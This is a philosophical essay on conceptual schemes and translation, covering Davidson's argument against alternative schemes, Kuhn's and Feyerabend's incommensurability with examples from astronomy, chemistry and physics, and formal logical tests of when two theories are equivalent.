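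A change of vocabulary is no better as a test of whether people's concepts have changed. Davidson imagines being a Minister of Scientific Language who tells people to talk about bodily states instead of feelings and intentions. They might obey but use the new words exactly as they had used the old ones, in which case their concepts would be the same as before.

Davidson accepted that two interpretations can differ even over whether a sentence is true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared them to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales. A reading of 30 degrees means a hot day in centigrade and frost in Fahrenheit, but this doesn't make temperature unreal. Unlike Quine, he concluded that there are facts about meaning and more than one way to record them.

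### Truths that we could not grasp

The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1986 that Davidson's view makes reality depend on what human minds can conceive. People with a permanent mental age of nine could never understand some things that other adults understand. Similarly, there could be beings whose minds exceed ours by as much as ours exceed those people's, and they might understand some truths that we never could. Nagel called Davidson an idealist for denying this possibility.

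Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, replies that Nagel explains why his own view is natural but doesn't address Davidson's reason for rejecting it, the link between truth and translation. Edward also argues that Davidson could accept the superior beings. He imagines a child who knows the rules of chess and watches a player resign. The players explain, in words the child knows, how the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, but the child cannot follow the explanation and never will. Likewise, superior beings might say things that translate into English but that no human could understand.

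This shows that having the words for a truth is different from being able to grasp it, but it is less clear that this helps Davidson. If no human could understand the English translations, only the superior beings could tell whether they were correct. We would have to take their word for it, and Davidson did not allow us to take the Saturnians' word for their translations of Plutonian. The chess case also leaves out Nagel's stronger possibility, that the beings have concepts we could never acquire, because the child already has every concept the explanation needs.

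"Our language" could mean English as it stands or English plus any words we could learn to add. If we can add words, far fewer languages will count as untranslatable, but then translating a language is hard to distinguish from learning it. Kuhn later relied on the distinction between translating and learning a language to defend incommensurability.

### Different schemes that people can translate

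Even if every language is translatable, there may still be alternative schemes. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) accuses Davidson of equivocating when he infers that there are none, and takes counterexamples from Davidson's own work.

In 1987, Putnam used an example against Davidson in which two logicians describe a world containing three individuals. One says that there are three objects. The other counts every combination of individuals as an object too, and says that there are seven: the three individuals, the three pairs and the whole group. The logicians seem to have different schemes, but the first can easily translate "there are seven objects" as "there are seven ways to choose one or more of the three individuals".

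Davidson could answer that the two logicians differ only in how they use the word "object", and that he never meant to deny that people classify things in different ways. He explicitly describes the view he attacked as one that makes failure of translation a necessary condition for a difference of schemes. If schemes in that sense can differ only by being untranslatable, showing that untranslatability makes no sense is enough to rule them out, which answers the charge that his argument is invalid.

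It also makes Davidson's conclusion much narrower than the title of his essay suggests. If a scheme is just a set of categories, the port officials at Nakaminato and today's seismologists have different schemes, and English speakers can explain both. Davidson allows for such contrasts when he says that a single language can describe even impressive conceptual changes. His argument doesn't show that "470 bales" and "magnitude 9" belong to the same set of categories.

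### Sentences that are neither true nor false

Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, makes a more ambitious attempt to rescue schemes. He thinks Davidson was wrong to identify a scheme with a language whose speakers hold most of its sentences true. On that view, people with different schemes disagree about which sentences are true, but each side regards most of the other's sentences as either true or false. Wang thinks this misdescribes the most interesting cases.

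Wang's main example is a Chinese physician who says that an excess of yin in the spleen causes a painful spleen. In traditional Chinese medicine, yin and yang are two parts of the body that must be in balance for a person to be healthy. Wang thinks a physician trained only in Western medicine would wonder what the point of saying this was, rather than call it false, because her theory gives her no way to assert or deny it. He cites Ian Hacking's similar remark that the trouble with many of the Renaissance physician Paracelsus's sentences is that we cannot attach truth or falsehood to them, not that they seem false. For Wang, two schemes differ when many of the central sentences of one are neither true nor false from the standpoint of the other.

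Wang also needs something that both schemes are about. Davidson had left a choice between raw experience, which is a myth, and experience that already involves concepts, which is not neutral between schemes. Wang chooses the second and denies that neutrality is necessary. He argues that people everywhere have evolved to recognize lasting objects in space and time, and that traditions build their different theories on this common experience. He compares a scheme and the beliefs formed within it to Wittgenstein's riverbed and its water, because the bed guides the water but is slowly reshaped by it.

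The proposal distinguishes denying a sentence from refusing to treat it as true or false, a difference that Davidson's choice between false belief and different concept leaves out. An interpreter can ask which of the two a person is doing. If the Western physician said, "No, too little yin causes that," she would be using the Chinese physician's concept and disputing a belief. If she said that the question did not arise for her, that would be some evidence that their concepts differ.

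However, she might refuse only because she has not studied Chinese medicine. If she studied it, she might conclude that yin does not exist and call the sentence false for that reason. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a sentence about something that doesn't exist is false or has no truth value. "The present king of France is bald" is the standard example. Two physicians who knew the same facts about yin could therefore give different answers because they disagreed about logic.

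The example also does not show that charity cannot get started. Both physicians can agree that the patient is in pain and where it hurts, although Wang claims that the two schemes share no truths to begin with. Davidson relies on everyday truths of this kind, and Wang's own account of common experience suggests that the physicians would share them. So Wang has described a serious but partial failure of translation, within a great deal of successful translation. That is enough to make talk of different schemes useful, though it falls well short of the separate worlds that Davidson was arguing against.

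### What charity costs

Charity has a drawback even if no one can interpret without it. Davidson's interpreter begins by matching the speaker's sentences with conditions that the interpreter believes hold, so the method itself produces much of the agreement the interpreter then finds.

Suppose some islanders use one word for cod, herring and whales. An interpreter who believes whales are fish translates the word as "fish", while one who knows whales are mammals translates it as "sea animal". Both find that the islanders are right to apply the word to whales, and each thinks, on the same evidence, that the islanders share his or her own view of whales. To learn what the islanders think, the interpreters would have to ask a question whose expected answer depends on the translation, such as whether whales have gills.

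Dresner discusses critics who call charity intellectual imperialism because it reduces other people's outlooks to the interpreter's. One of his replies is that charity requires agreement only on everyday matters. That allows for large differences in religion or ethics, but it would not have helped with the whales, which are an everyday matter to people who fish. A better reply, which he takes from Robert Wachbroit, is that interpreters should expect speakers to believe what the interpreters would have believed in the speakers' position and with their information. This allows for mistakes that can be explained, as Davidson also intended.

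Dresner's practical advice is sometimes less careful. Writing about Israelis and Palestinians, he suggests that the two sides approach their opposed accounts of 1948 by first establishing who fled and who was deported. Starting from detailed facts seems sensible. But he also recommends choosing the interpretation that maximizes agreement, and Davidson's argument shows at most that there must be a great deal of agreement somewhere. It gives no reason to prefer agreement on any particular point, and a reader who always prefers it will miss real disagreements. Anthropologists face the same temptation to find agreement when people tell them something that sounds plainly false.

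The shipwreck certificate from Nakaminato shows how charity can mislead a historian. A translator who knows that a tsunami reached Japan that week could render the officials' "high waves" as "tsunami", which would make the officials agree with modern seismologists about what kept the boat out of port. But anyone in the officials' position, with no earthquake to go by and a storm that evening, might well have thought the waves were ordinary. Keeping "high waves" leaves that possibility open and avoids crediting the officials with a discovery they may never have made.

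## Incommensurability: when old and new categories cut across each other

Keeping an old author's words can mislead readers who don't know how the author used them. Kuhn discovered this in the 1940s as a physics graduate student trying to read Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, some passages looked like nonsense to him until he saw that the Greek word usually translated as "motion" covered growth, decay and other changes as well as movement from place to place.

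In 1962 Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both called certain successive theories incommensurable. The word comes from Greek geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. Kuhn eventually took the claim about theories to mean that there is no common language into which both can be translated without loss.

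We can still compare incommensurable lengths. The diagonal of a one-metre square is between 1.41 and 1.42 metres long, and we can narrow that range as far as we like. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, quotes Kuhn using the geometry to correct readers who thought he meant that incommensurable theories can't be compared.

### From different worlds to a few words

Those readers had some excuse, because Kuhn used "incommensurability" for several different things in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). After a revolution, scientists use some of the old words in new senses. They may also disagree with their predecessors about what a theory has to explain. For example, many people at first rejected Newton's theory because it did not explain why bodies attract each other, but his successors stopped treating that as a proper question. Kuhn also included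 his idea that the two sides work in different worlds, which he admitted he could not explain any further.

Kuhn (1983), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, recalled that he had used the term "incommensurability" more broadly than Feyerabend, but that Feyerabend had made more sweeping claims. Feyerabend applied it only to concepts, and only to theories general enough to affect a whole worldview, but he thought that such a theory changes the meaning of every prediction derived from it. For an Aristotelian, "the ball fell down" means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, while for a Newtonian it means that gravity pulled the ball towards the centre of the Earth. So if one predicts that the ball will fall and the other predicts that it won't, they do not strictly contradict each other.

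This seems too strong, since both can see that the ball is on the floor, whatever they think moved it. But Feyerabend still thought experiments could help choose between such theories. His main example was Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. Einstein predicted its statistics from the theory that heat is the motion of molecules, and Jean Perrin confirmed the prediction. The older theory of heat could not explain the jiggling. Feyerabend thought the result counted against the older theory even though the two sides had no neutral language for reporting it.

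By 1983 Kuhn had narrowed his claim to "local" incommensurability, on which most words keep their meanings when theories change and only a small group of interdefined terms resists translation. He said he had meant this all along. Sankey finds little sign of it in the 1962 book. McDowell, in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, disagrees, partly because of how that book describes the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. In Kuhn's account, long before Lavoisier had any part in discovering oxygen, he suspected that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere. The discovery could answer his earlier question only if words like "burning" and "atmosphere" had kept their meanings.

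### Why some words have no translation

A change of meaning does not by itself prevent translation. Sankey points out that if two words swapped meanings, a translator could swap them back, and that a phrase can often stand in for a missing word. Kuhn needed to explain why no phrase would do for certain terms, and he based his explanation on the way classifications work.

Kuhn was interested in kind terms, such as "dog", "gold" and "liquid", which people use to state laws and other generalizations. His no-overlap principle says that two kinds in the same classification cannot share members unless one kind contains the other. For example, every dog is a mammal, but no dog is a cat. People expect certain behaviour from anything of a given kind, so if something belonged to two kinds that only partly overlapped, they could have conflicting expectations about it.

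Suppose an old kind and a new kind share some members, but each also has members the other lacks. People who use the new classification can't simply add the old kind to it, because that would break the principle. They can list the old kind's members or describe them in a phrase, but they would not use the phrase to predict how things behave, as the old speakers used their word.

The principle is hard to believe as a rule about all categories. "Pet" and "reptile" overlap, since some lizards are pets, and this causes no confusion. The principle is more plausible for categories that appear in scientific laws, but even there an overlap is a problem only if the laws conflict about things that belong to both categories.

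A person can also learn a language without being able to translate it. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn says that Quine's linguist is really a language learner. A linguist who succeeds becomes bilingual but may still be unable to write a translation manual. Quine thought that many manuals would fit the evidence, while Kuhn thought that often none would. The distinction between learning and translating lets Kuhn answer Davidson's complaint that he described older science in modern terms. A historian who does this well is teaching readers part of the older language.

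For a while Kuhn cited Quine's indeterminacy of translation in support of his own view. Sankey thinks this was misleading. Kuhn held that translators of old science always lose something, which assumes that the original had a definite meaning. Quine denied this.

One could reply to Kuhn that if historians can add Aristotle's terms to English, then English can express what Aristotle said. Kuhn accepts that historians can add the terms, but only if they keep Aristotle's terms separate from the modern ones and everyone knows which set is in use. Whether to call this translation is partly a verbal question. The problems that arise when people mix the two sets matter more.

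### Seven planets or six

In Ptolemy's astronomy, the planets were the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, and they circled the Earth. For Copernicus, the planets were Mercury, Venus, the Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, and they circled the Sun. Five bodies are on both lists. The Sun and the Moon are only on Ptolemy's, and the Earth is only on Copernicus's, so neither category contains the other.

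If only reference matters, the old word "planet" has a good translation. McDowell allows that a modern expression could pick out the same bodies, and "one of the seven bodies that wander among the fixed stars" does so. On this translation, "the Sun is a planet" is true, as it should be. But the phrase does not have the old word's inferential role. A Ptolemaic astronomer who learned that something was a planet could infer that it circled the Earth. Modern readers can't infer this from the phrase, because they know that Mars circles the Sun.

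Translating Copernican claims into Ptolemaic terms works even less well. Kuhn's example is the Copernican sentence "planets orbit the Sun". It is incoherent if "planet" has its Ptolemaic meaning, because the Sun is then one of the planets and would have to orbit itself. Copernicus therefore had to replace the old concept rather than just add a new one beside it.

Astronomers of both schools can still compare the theories by predicting where Mars will appear in the sky on a given night and then looking. Feyerabend did not even count the two theories as incommensurable, because he thought theories of the planets were not general enough to affect everything else.

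Kuhn's early remarks about the word "earth" are less convincing. He wrote in 1962 that the people who called Copernicus mad for saying the Earth moved were not simply wrong, because part of what they meant by "earth" was fixed position. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, replies that for a realist the word can only refer to the thing we stand on, and people can refer to that thing while being wrong about whether it moves. Kuhn later came close to agreeing. McDowell quotes him praising a theory of reference that lets us trace the Earth, Mars and other individual bodies through the Copernican revolution, though Kuhn added that we could not use it to trace the kind "planet" in the same way.

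### Gold and water

Kuhn was praising the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. On this theory, people first attach a name to something in front of them, and later speakers pick up the name from earlier ones. The name keeps referring to the same thing even if everyone's beliefs about it change. For a word like "gold", the first speakers name a sample, and the word then applies to anything of the same kind.

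Putnam (1973) attacked the assumption that knowing a word's meaning is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes and rivers contain a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart. Putnam held that "water" nevertheless referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

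If Putnam is right, two theories can be about the same things even when they describe them very differently. Raatikainen reports that some philosophers, including Richard Boyd and Philip Kitcher, welcomed the idea that shared reference is enough for comparing theories, but that many philosophers of science have criticized it.

Kuhn thought the causal theory came very close to working for "gold". People in most cultures have had a word for gold and have applied it to much the same samples, which modern chemists identify by their atomic number, 79. He thought "water" was different, because H₂O also includes ice and steam. In 1750 chemists still classified substances largely by whether they were solid, liquid or gas, and took being liquid to be essential to water. They did not adopt a classification in which one substance could exist in all three states until the 1780s. So the modern match for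 the chemists' old word is "liquid H₂O", which combines two properties. Once two are necessary, someone has to decide which properties make a thing the same kind as the original sample, and the causal theory was supposed to avoid that question.

Norton describes a general version of this difficulty. Pointing at a cat and saying "cat" does not by itself settle whether the word applies to cats, furry things or all living things.

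Putnam could answer that the chemists of 1750 were talking about H₂O and were wrong to think it had to be liquid, just as people were once wrong to think the Earth had to be still. That answer is fairly strong for ordinary speakers, who had always watched ice melt. Kuhn concedes in a note that the everyday word "water" has behaved much like "gold". But his argument is about chemists, who had a theory of what made two samples the same substance and later replaced it.

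### Which uses of "dephlogisticated air" meant oxygen

Before Lavoisier, most chemists thought that things burn by giving off a substance called phlogiston. Joseph Priestley, an English chemist who defended this theory, explained that its supporters took a metal to be a compound of phlogiston and a powdery "calx". Lavoisier's supporters held that the metal was a simple substance that became a calx by absorbing pure air. So the two sides disagreed about which substances were simple and which were compounds.

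Priestley heated the calx of mercury in a closed chamber and collected the gas that came off, which Lavoisier called oxygen. *Chemical Revolution*, a set of lecture slides, reports that candles flared in the gas and that mice stayed conscious in it longer than in common air. According to the slides, Priestley called it "dephlogisticated air" because it seemed to let burning things give off more phlogiston than common air did.

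"Dephlogisticated air" can't be translated as "oxygen" everywhere. It literally means air without its phlogiston, and since phlogiston does not exist, the literal meaning describes nothing that Priestley could have collected. Kitcher proposed in 1978 that different uses of the expression refer to different things, depending on what led the speaker to use it. On this account, Priestley was referring to oxygen when he reported what happened in his apparatus, but to nothing when he had in mind whatever is left after air loses its phlogiston.

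| In Priestley's terms | In modern terms |
|---|---|
| Heating the calx of mercury releases dephlogisticated air | Heating mercury oxide releases oxygen |
| Mice last longer in dephlogisticated air than in common air | Mice last longer in oxygen than in ordinary air |
| Dephlogisticated air is air that has lost its phlogiston | No rendering |
| A metal is a compound of its calx and phlogiston | No rendering |

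Kuhn argued that we can't translate the last two sentences just by replacing "phlogiston" with a description, such as "the substance that burning things give off". The full description uses other words from the same cluster, such as "principle" and "element", whose meanings have also changed. A reader has to learn these words together. A modern chemist can explain each of them, but the modern classification has no kinds that match them.

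Kitcher's proposal works well for the first two sentences in the table. It is harder to apply to a sentence like "candles flare in dephlogisticated air because it can take up more phlogiston". The first half reports an experiment, and the second half explains the result using phlogiston theory. Priestley could easily have had both the experiment and the theory in mind when he used the expression "dephlogisticated air", and it is hard to see what would settle whether he was referring to oxygen.

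Kuhn accepted that something like the causal theory could identify what eighteenth-century chemists referred to, when they referred to anything. But according to McDowell, he thought this was only a first step towards interpreting them. If a translator writes "oxygen" in some places and leaves gaps in others, readers will learn what Priestley observed but not why he expected it. This seems right, though it matters more to a historian than to someone who only wants to know which of Priestley's reports were true.

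Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, reports another objection to using causes alone to fix reference, that it makes reference too easy. If "phlogiston" referred to whatever was responsible for burning, it might have referred to oxygen all along, and the theory's supporters could hardly have failed to refer to something. Hao combines causes with descriptions so that a term can fail to refer. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, accepts that some of the central terms of phlogiston theory referred, but does not think much depends on it. He argues that the theory got part of the world's causal structure right, which could be true whatever its terms referred to.

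Chemists at the time had plenty of shared vocabulary to argue with. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* discusses Kitcher's view that neither theory clearly fitted the evidence better at first, but that new evidence in the 1780s counted against phlogiston. The main evidence was that a metal gains weight when it turns into a calx, which suggests that it absorbs something. Both sides could measure this with a balance. Klein (2014) goes further and disputes that the two systems belonged to different theoretical traditions, citing the chemists' quantitative methods and their established ideas about chemical substances. That would be a problem for Kuhn's talk of different worlds, but much less of one for local incommensurability.

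### What Newtonians meant by "mass"

Physicists usually say that Newton's laws follow from Einstein's for objects moving much slower than light. Kuhn objected in 1962 that the laws they derive this way are not really Newton's, because "mass" in them still means Einstein's mass, which can be converted into energy, while Newton's is always conserved.

Kuhn's later account of how students learn the word "mass" shows what he meant by an interdefined cluster. Some students learn what mass is from Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and then treat the law of gravity as an empirical discovery. Others learn it from the law of gravity and treat the second law as the discovery. Ordinarily nobody can tell the two groups apart. But if the Moon's orbit didn't match the predictions, the first group would be free to revise the law of gravity, and the others the second law. Kuhn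 thought that nobody could revise both laws at once without changing what "mass" meant. He admitted that real students learn from a mixture of examples, so the two groups are an idealization.

Relativity offers two quantities that could be what Newtonians were talking about. A body's rest mass, m₀, is the same at every speed. Its relativistic mass, m, depends on its speed v and on the speed of light c:

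m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

At 0.6 of the speed of light, v²/c² is 0.36 and √(1 − v²/c²) is 0.8, so a body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg. At the Earth's orbital speed, about 30 kilometres a second, the two masses differ by only about five micrograms per kilogram, so Newtonians had no reason to distinguish them.

Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there is no fact about whether the Newtonians' word "mass" referred to rest mass or relativistic mass. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word "partially" referred to both. Newtonians believed that a body's mass does not depend on its speed, which is true only of rest mass, and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. On Field's account, a Newtonian's sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither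 true nor false.

| Newtonian sentence | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass | Field's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun has more mass than the Earth | True | True | True |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |

The body moving at 0.6 of the speed of light shows why the readings differ on momentum. In units where the speed of light is 1, its momentum is 0.75. Its relativistic mass times its velocity gives 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, but its rest mass times its velocity gives only 1 × 0.6 = 0.6.

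"Mass does not depend on speed" is also neither true nor false by this rule. But if a Newtonian joins both claims with "and", the resulting sentence is false, because each reading makes one of the claims false. So Field can say that the Newtonians were wrong without saying which of their two beliefs was the mistake, and he can compare the theories without a modern word that translates "mass".

Norton thinks that "mass" refers to the same property for the Newtonians and for Einstein, roughly a body's resistance to acceleration. He compares this to working out how many coins are in a bag by weighing them. If each coin weighs about 5 grams and together they weigh 51 grams, there are ten coins, because the number of coins must be whole. Similarly, people who are slightly wrong about a thing can still refer to it if nothing else is close to what they describe.

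This is a good reply in the case of "earth", but mass is a hard case for it because rest mass and relativistic mass are nearly equal at ordinary speeds. Norton could point out that most physicists now use "mass" only for rest mass. That is a good reason to think rest mass is the more useful quantity, but it does not show that Newtonians were referring to it.

Wang thinks that schemes differ when sentences of one are neither true nor false in the other. In *Taxonomy, truth-value gaps and incommensurability*, Wang (2002) discusses a similar case, the Newtonian claim that two events are simultaneous. In relativity, if light could not travel from one event to the other in the time between them, their order depends on the frame of reference, so the claim has no truth value until someone specifies a frame. Field's rule gives the same result if we treat each frame as a possible reading. Unlike the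 claim that a metal contains phlogiston, this one is easy to restate in modern terms, so a sentence can lack a truth value without being very hard to translate.

### Whether Kuhn could accept causal reference

Many philosophers have thought that the causal theory of reference refutes Kuhn. On their reading, he assumed that a scientific term refers to whatever fits a theory's description, so a new theory brings new referents. If causes fix reference instead, a term can keep the same referent when the theory changes.

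McDowell argues that this misreads Kuhn, who called the causal account of reference "a great advance" and thought that something similar should apply to natural kinds. Kuhn disagreed about how often people name a kind. Showing someone a galvanometer needle that moves because of electric charge will not teach them to recognize charge in a thunderstorm. They need several examples, along with contrasting ones, such as a needle that moves because of a magnet. After a revolution, teachers use different examples and contrasts and so name the kinds again, which Kuhn called redubbing. On his view, "water" was redubbed in the chemical revolution, but "gold" was not.

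Other recent scholars have noticed Kuhn's interest in the causal theory but read him differently. Rupert Read and Wes Sharrock think he decisively undermined the theory. Jouni-Matti Kuukkanen thinks he held a flexible version of the description theory, on which a term refers to things that have enough of the properties people associate with it. McDowell objects that, for Kuhn, people share a kind term when they sort things into the same groups, even if they use quite different properties to do so.

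McDowell's reading fits what Kuhn wrote about planets and gold better than the view that Kuhn simply rejected causal reference does. On McDowell's reading, showing that two theories share referents is not enough to refute Kuhn. He could agree that Ptolemy and Copernicus were both talking about Mars and still deny that "planet" can be translated in a way that keeps its place in the old classification.

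It is less clear whether Kuhn could then still deny, as he and Feyerabend both did, that successive theories get closer to the truth. If both astronomers were talking about Mars, it is hard to deny that Copernicus was nearer the truth about what it circles. Kuhn's view of the categories themselves is easier to defend. When astronomers voted in 2006 to stop counting Pluto as a planet, they changed what "planet" refers to without changing any prediction of where Pluto would be.

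## Formal tests for whether two theories are equivalent

Kuhn thought that for some pairs of theories, every translation loses something. Logicians have tried to define exactly when a translation loses nothing. Most of their tests are for theories in first-order logic, a formal language with signs for "and", "not", "every", "some" and "is the same as", plus whatever vocabulary a theory needs. Here, a theory is a list of axioms. A model of the theory consists of a collection of objects and a meaning for each word in the vocabulary, which together make all the axioms true.

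The simplest test is logical equivalence, which two theories pass if they have exactly the same models, which amounts to having the same consequences. As Barrett and Halvorson point out in *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence*, only theories with the same vocabulary can pass. Suppose two historians put days in order, one using only the word "before" and the other only "no later than". Their theories have different consequences because the sentences contain different words, but nobody would think the historians disagree about time.

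### Defining one vocabulary in another

Glymour's test, definitional equivalence, allows new words to be added to each theory by definition. A definition states that the new word applies exactly when some formula in the old vocabulary holds. The new word makes some things shorter to express, but adding it implies nothing new in the old vocabulary. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if we can add definitions of each theory's words to the other so that the two enlarged theories are logically equivalent.

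Barrett and Halvorson (2015), in *Morita Equivalence*, mention strict and non-strict orderings as an example, and the historians' theories are of this kind. With < for "before", the first historian's axioms are:

- No day is before itself.
- If x < y and y < z, then x < z.
- For any x and y, either x < y, x = y or y < x.

With ≤ for "no later than", the other historian's axioms are:

- If x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x = y.
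- If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z.
- For any x and y, either x ≤ y or y ≤ x.

Each historian can define the other's word:

- x ≤ y if and only if x < y or x = y.
- x < y if and only if x ≤ y and x ≠ y.

With the definition of ≤ added, the "before" theory implies the other theory's axioms. Of any two days, either one is before the other or they are the same day, so x ≤ y or y ≤ x. If x ≤ y and y ≤ x held for different days, each would be before the other, so x would be before itself, which is impossible. Finally, if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, there are two cases. If x < y and y < z, then x < z, and so x ≤ z. If x = y or y = z, then x ≤ z follows by substitution.

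The reverse also works. No day is before itself, since x < x would require x ≠ x. For two different days, x ≤ y or y ≤ x, so one is before the other. If x < y and y < z, then x ≤ z. The days x and z must also differ, because if they were the same, x ≤ y and y ≤ x would both hold and x would equal y, which x < y rules out.

The last step is to check that translating a formula and then translating it back gives an equivalent formula. The formula x < y becomes "x ≤ y and x ≠ y", and translating back gives "(x < y or x = y) and x ≠ y". The last clause rules out x = y, which leaves x < y. In the other direction, x ≤ y becomes "x < y or x = y" and then "(x ≤ y and x ≠ y) or x = y". That is equivalent to x ≤ y, because x ≤ x always holds. So each enlarged theory implies the other's axioms and definition, and the two are logically equivalent.

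Translating either formula into the other theory and back gives a different string of symbols, but the axioms of the formula's own theory prove the result equivalent to the original. The test requires only this equivalence.

### Translations that do not undo each other

Quine proposed a looser criterion in 1975. He counted two formulations as the same theory if they make the same predictions and the first can be made logically equivalent to the second by replacing each of its predicates with a formula of the second. Barrett and Halvorson show by example that the second condition is too easy to meet.

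Suppose two theories about the boats in a harbour both have the words "wooden" and "red" in their vocabulary. According to the full theory, there is exactly one boat, and it is wooden and red. According to the partial theory, there is exactly one boat, and it is wooden. To turn the partial theory into the full one, we replace "wooden" with "wooden and red" and leave "red" alone. To turn the full theory into the partial one, we replace both words with "wooden", since "wooden and wooden" just means "wooden".

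Each theory translates exactly into the other, yet only the partial theory leaves the boat's colour open. The problem appears when we translate a sentence from the partial theory into the full theory and back. The first translation leaves "the boat is red" unchanged, but the second turns it into "the boat is wooden". The partial theory implies that the boat is wooden but not that it is red, so the two sentences are not equivalent in that theory.

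Quine would have rejected this pair because anyone can look at the boat. But the same thing could happen with two words for unobservable things, and then requiring equal predictions wouldn't help.

The remedy is to require a translation in each direction such that translating any formula into the other theory and back gives a formula equivalent to the original. Barrett and Halvorson prove that for theories with no shared vocabulary this is the same requirement as definitional equivalence. They also point out that if one of two theories related in this way settles every question it can express, so does the other. Only the full theory of the harbour does this, so no pair of translations could make it equivalent to the partial one.

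### Defining new kinds of object

Definitional equivalence is too strict for some purposes, because its definitions can introduce new words but not new objects. Geometers can present Euclid's geometry as a theory of points, of lines, or of both. These theories have different kinds of object, so they are not definitionally equivalent, although geometers move freely between them.

Barrett and Halvorson therefore also let a theory define new kinds of object. A new kind can consist of pairs of old objects, combine two old kinds, include only the old objects that satisfy some formula, or result from treating old objects as identical when a certain relation holds between them. Two theories are Morita equivalent if a series of such steps, along with ordinary definitions, can extend them to logically equivalent theories.

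Someone who starts with points can define lines by forming pairs of points, keeping only the pairs whose points are different, and counting two pairs as the same line when all four points lie on one straight line. Barrett and Halvorson prove that every sentence of the enlarged theory has an equivalent in the original vocabulary, so defining lines this way adds no new claim.

Logicians also use a related test called bi-interpretability, which requires each theory to build a copy of the other from its own objects, much as we can build fractions from pairs of whole numbers by counting 1/2 and 2/4 as the same. Copying a theory into the other and back must yield a copy of the original objects, and the theory must be able to define which object matches which copy. As *Testing definitional equivalence of theories via automorphism groups* (2022) explains, Morita equivalence and bi-interpretability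 are both weaker than definitional equivalence, so any two theories that are definitionally equivalent also pass these tests.

March objects to Morita equivalence in *On some examples from first-order logic as motivation for categorical equivalence*, arguing that theories can be Morita equivalent and still differ. Suppose one chemist's theory has the axiom that every substance is either simple or a compound and none is both, while another chemist's theory starts with two kinds of object, simple substances and compounds. If there is at least one of each, the theories are Morita equivalent. But the first chemist might discover a substance that was neither, which would make the first theory false, whereas the discovery couldn't even be described in the second theory. March is right that this is a difference, but it concerns how the theories could fail, and Morita equivalence only compares the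 situations in which they are true.

### Three things or seven

Morita equivalence applies neatly to Putnam's example of two logicians who count the objects in the same small world. One, whom Putnam associated with Carnap, counts three objects. The other, an unnamed Polish logician, also counts sums such as a+b and gets seven. With n individuals, the Polish logician counts 2ⁿ − 1 objects, because each individual can be in or out of a sum and the empty combination doesn't count.

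The two theories are not definitionally equivalent, because a model of one has three objects and a model of the other has seven. But Carnap can define the missing objects. He forms all 27 ordered triples of his three individuals, allowing repeats, and counts two triples as the same object when they contain the same individuals. So (a, a, b) and (b, a, b) both stand for a+b. Three triples contain one individual, eighteen contain two and six contain all three. These groups give three, three and one objects, for a total of seven. The Polish logician can recover Carnap's three objects by picking out the objects with no smaller parts.

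This gives a translation in each direction for the sentence "there are at least four things", which the Polish logician accepts and Carnap rejects.

| Speaker | Translation for the other logician | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| The Polish logician | There are at least four ways to choose one or more things | True |
| Carnap | There are at least four things with no smaller parts | False |

The translations also undo each other. Translating Carnap's sentence back gives "there are at least four ways to choose one or more things so that no smaller choice is possible within them". Only a choice of a single thing meets that condition, so the sentence again means that there are at least four things.

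Putnam concluded that both logicians are right, and that it makes no sense to ask how many objects there really are until someone decides how to use the word "object". Eli Hirsch developed this into a view called quantifier variance, on which "there is" could have several meanings, none of which is the single correct one. Hirsch also appeals to charitable interpretation. If Carnap can interpret everything the Polish logician asserts as true, he has little reason to interpret any of it as false.

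Theodore Sider disagrees. He extends Lewis's idea of naturalness from properties to "there is", and holds that one meaning of the phrase matches the structure of the world better than the others. If the logicians both use "there is" with that meaning, they contradict each other, and at most one can be right. A translation would then show only that they could have meant different things by the phrase, not that they actually did.

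The formal result doesn't settle this dispute. In the theory that connects the two logicians, individuals and sums are separate kinds, and each use of "there are" applies to one kind, but Hirsch and Sider are arguing about a "there are" that covers everything. Putnam had also used the geometries of points and of lines to argue for his view. In *From Geometry to Conceptual Relativity*, Barrett and Halvorson (2016) show that those geometries are equivalent in a precise sense, but argue that this does not undermine metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is a definite way whatever scheme we use to describe it.

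For a world of three individuals, Hirsch seems to have the better case, because it is hard to say what the logicians disagree about once each can restate everything the other asserts. Sider has to claim that "there is" has a most natural meaning, and neither logician's evidence could support that claim. But the small example helps Hirsch, because triples can represent sums of at most three individuals. If the number of individuals were unlimited, Carnap would have to talk about collections of any size, and the Polish logician could fairly ask whether those collections were things.

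### Matching models instead of sentences

Physicists rarely write their theories in first-order logic. *Found in Translation* (2025) describes physical theories broadly as collections of mathematical structures, which first-order logic often cannot fully characterize. For such theories, Halvorson and Weatherall proposed a test that compares their models directly.

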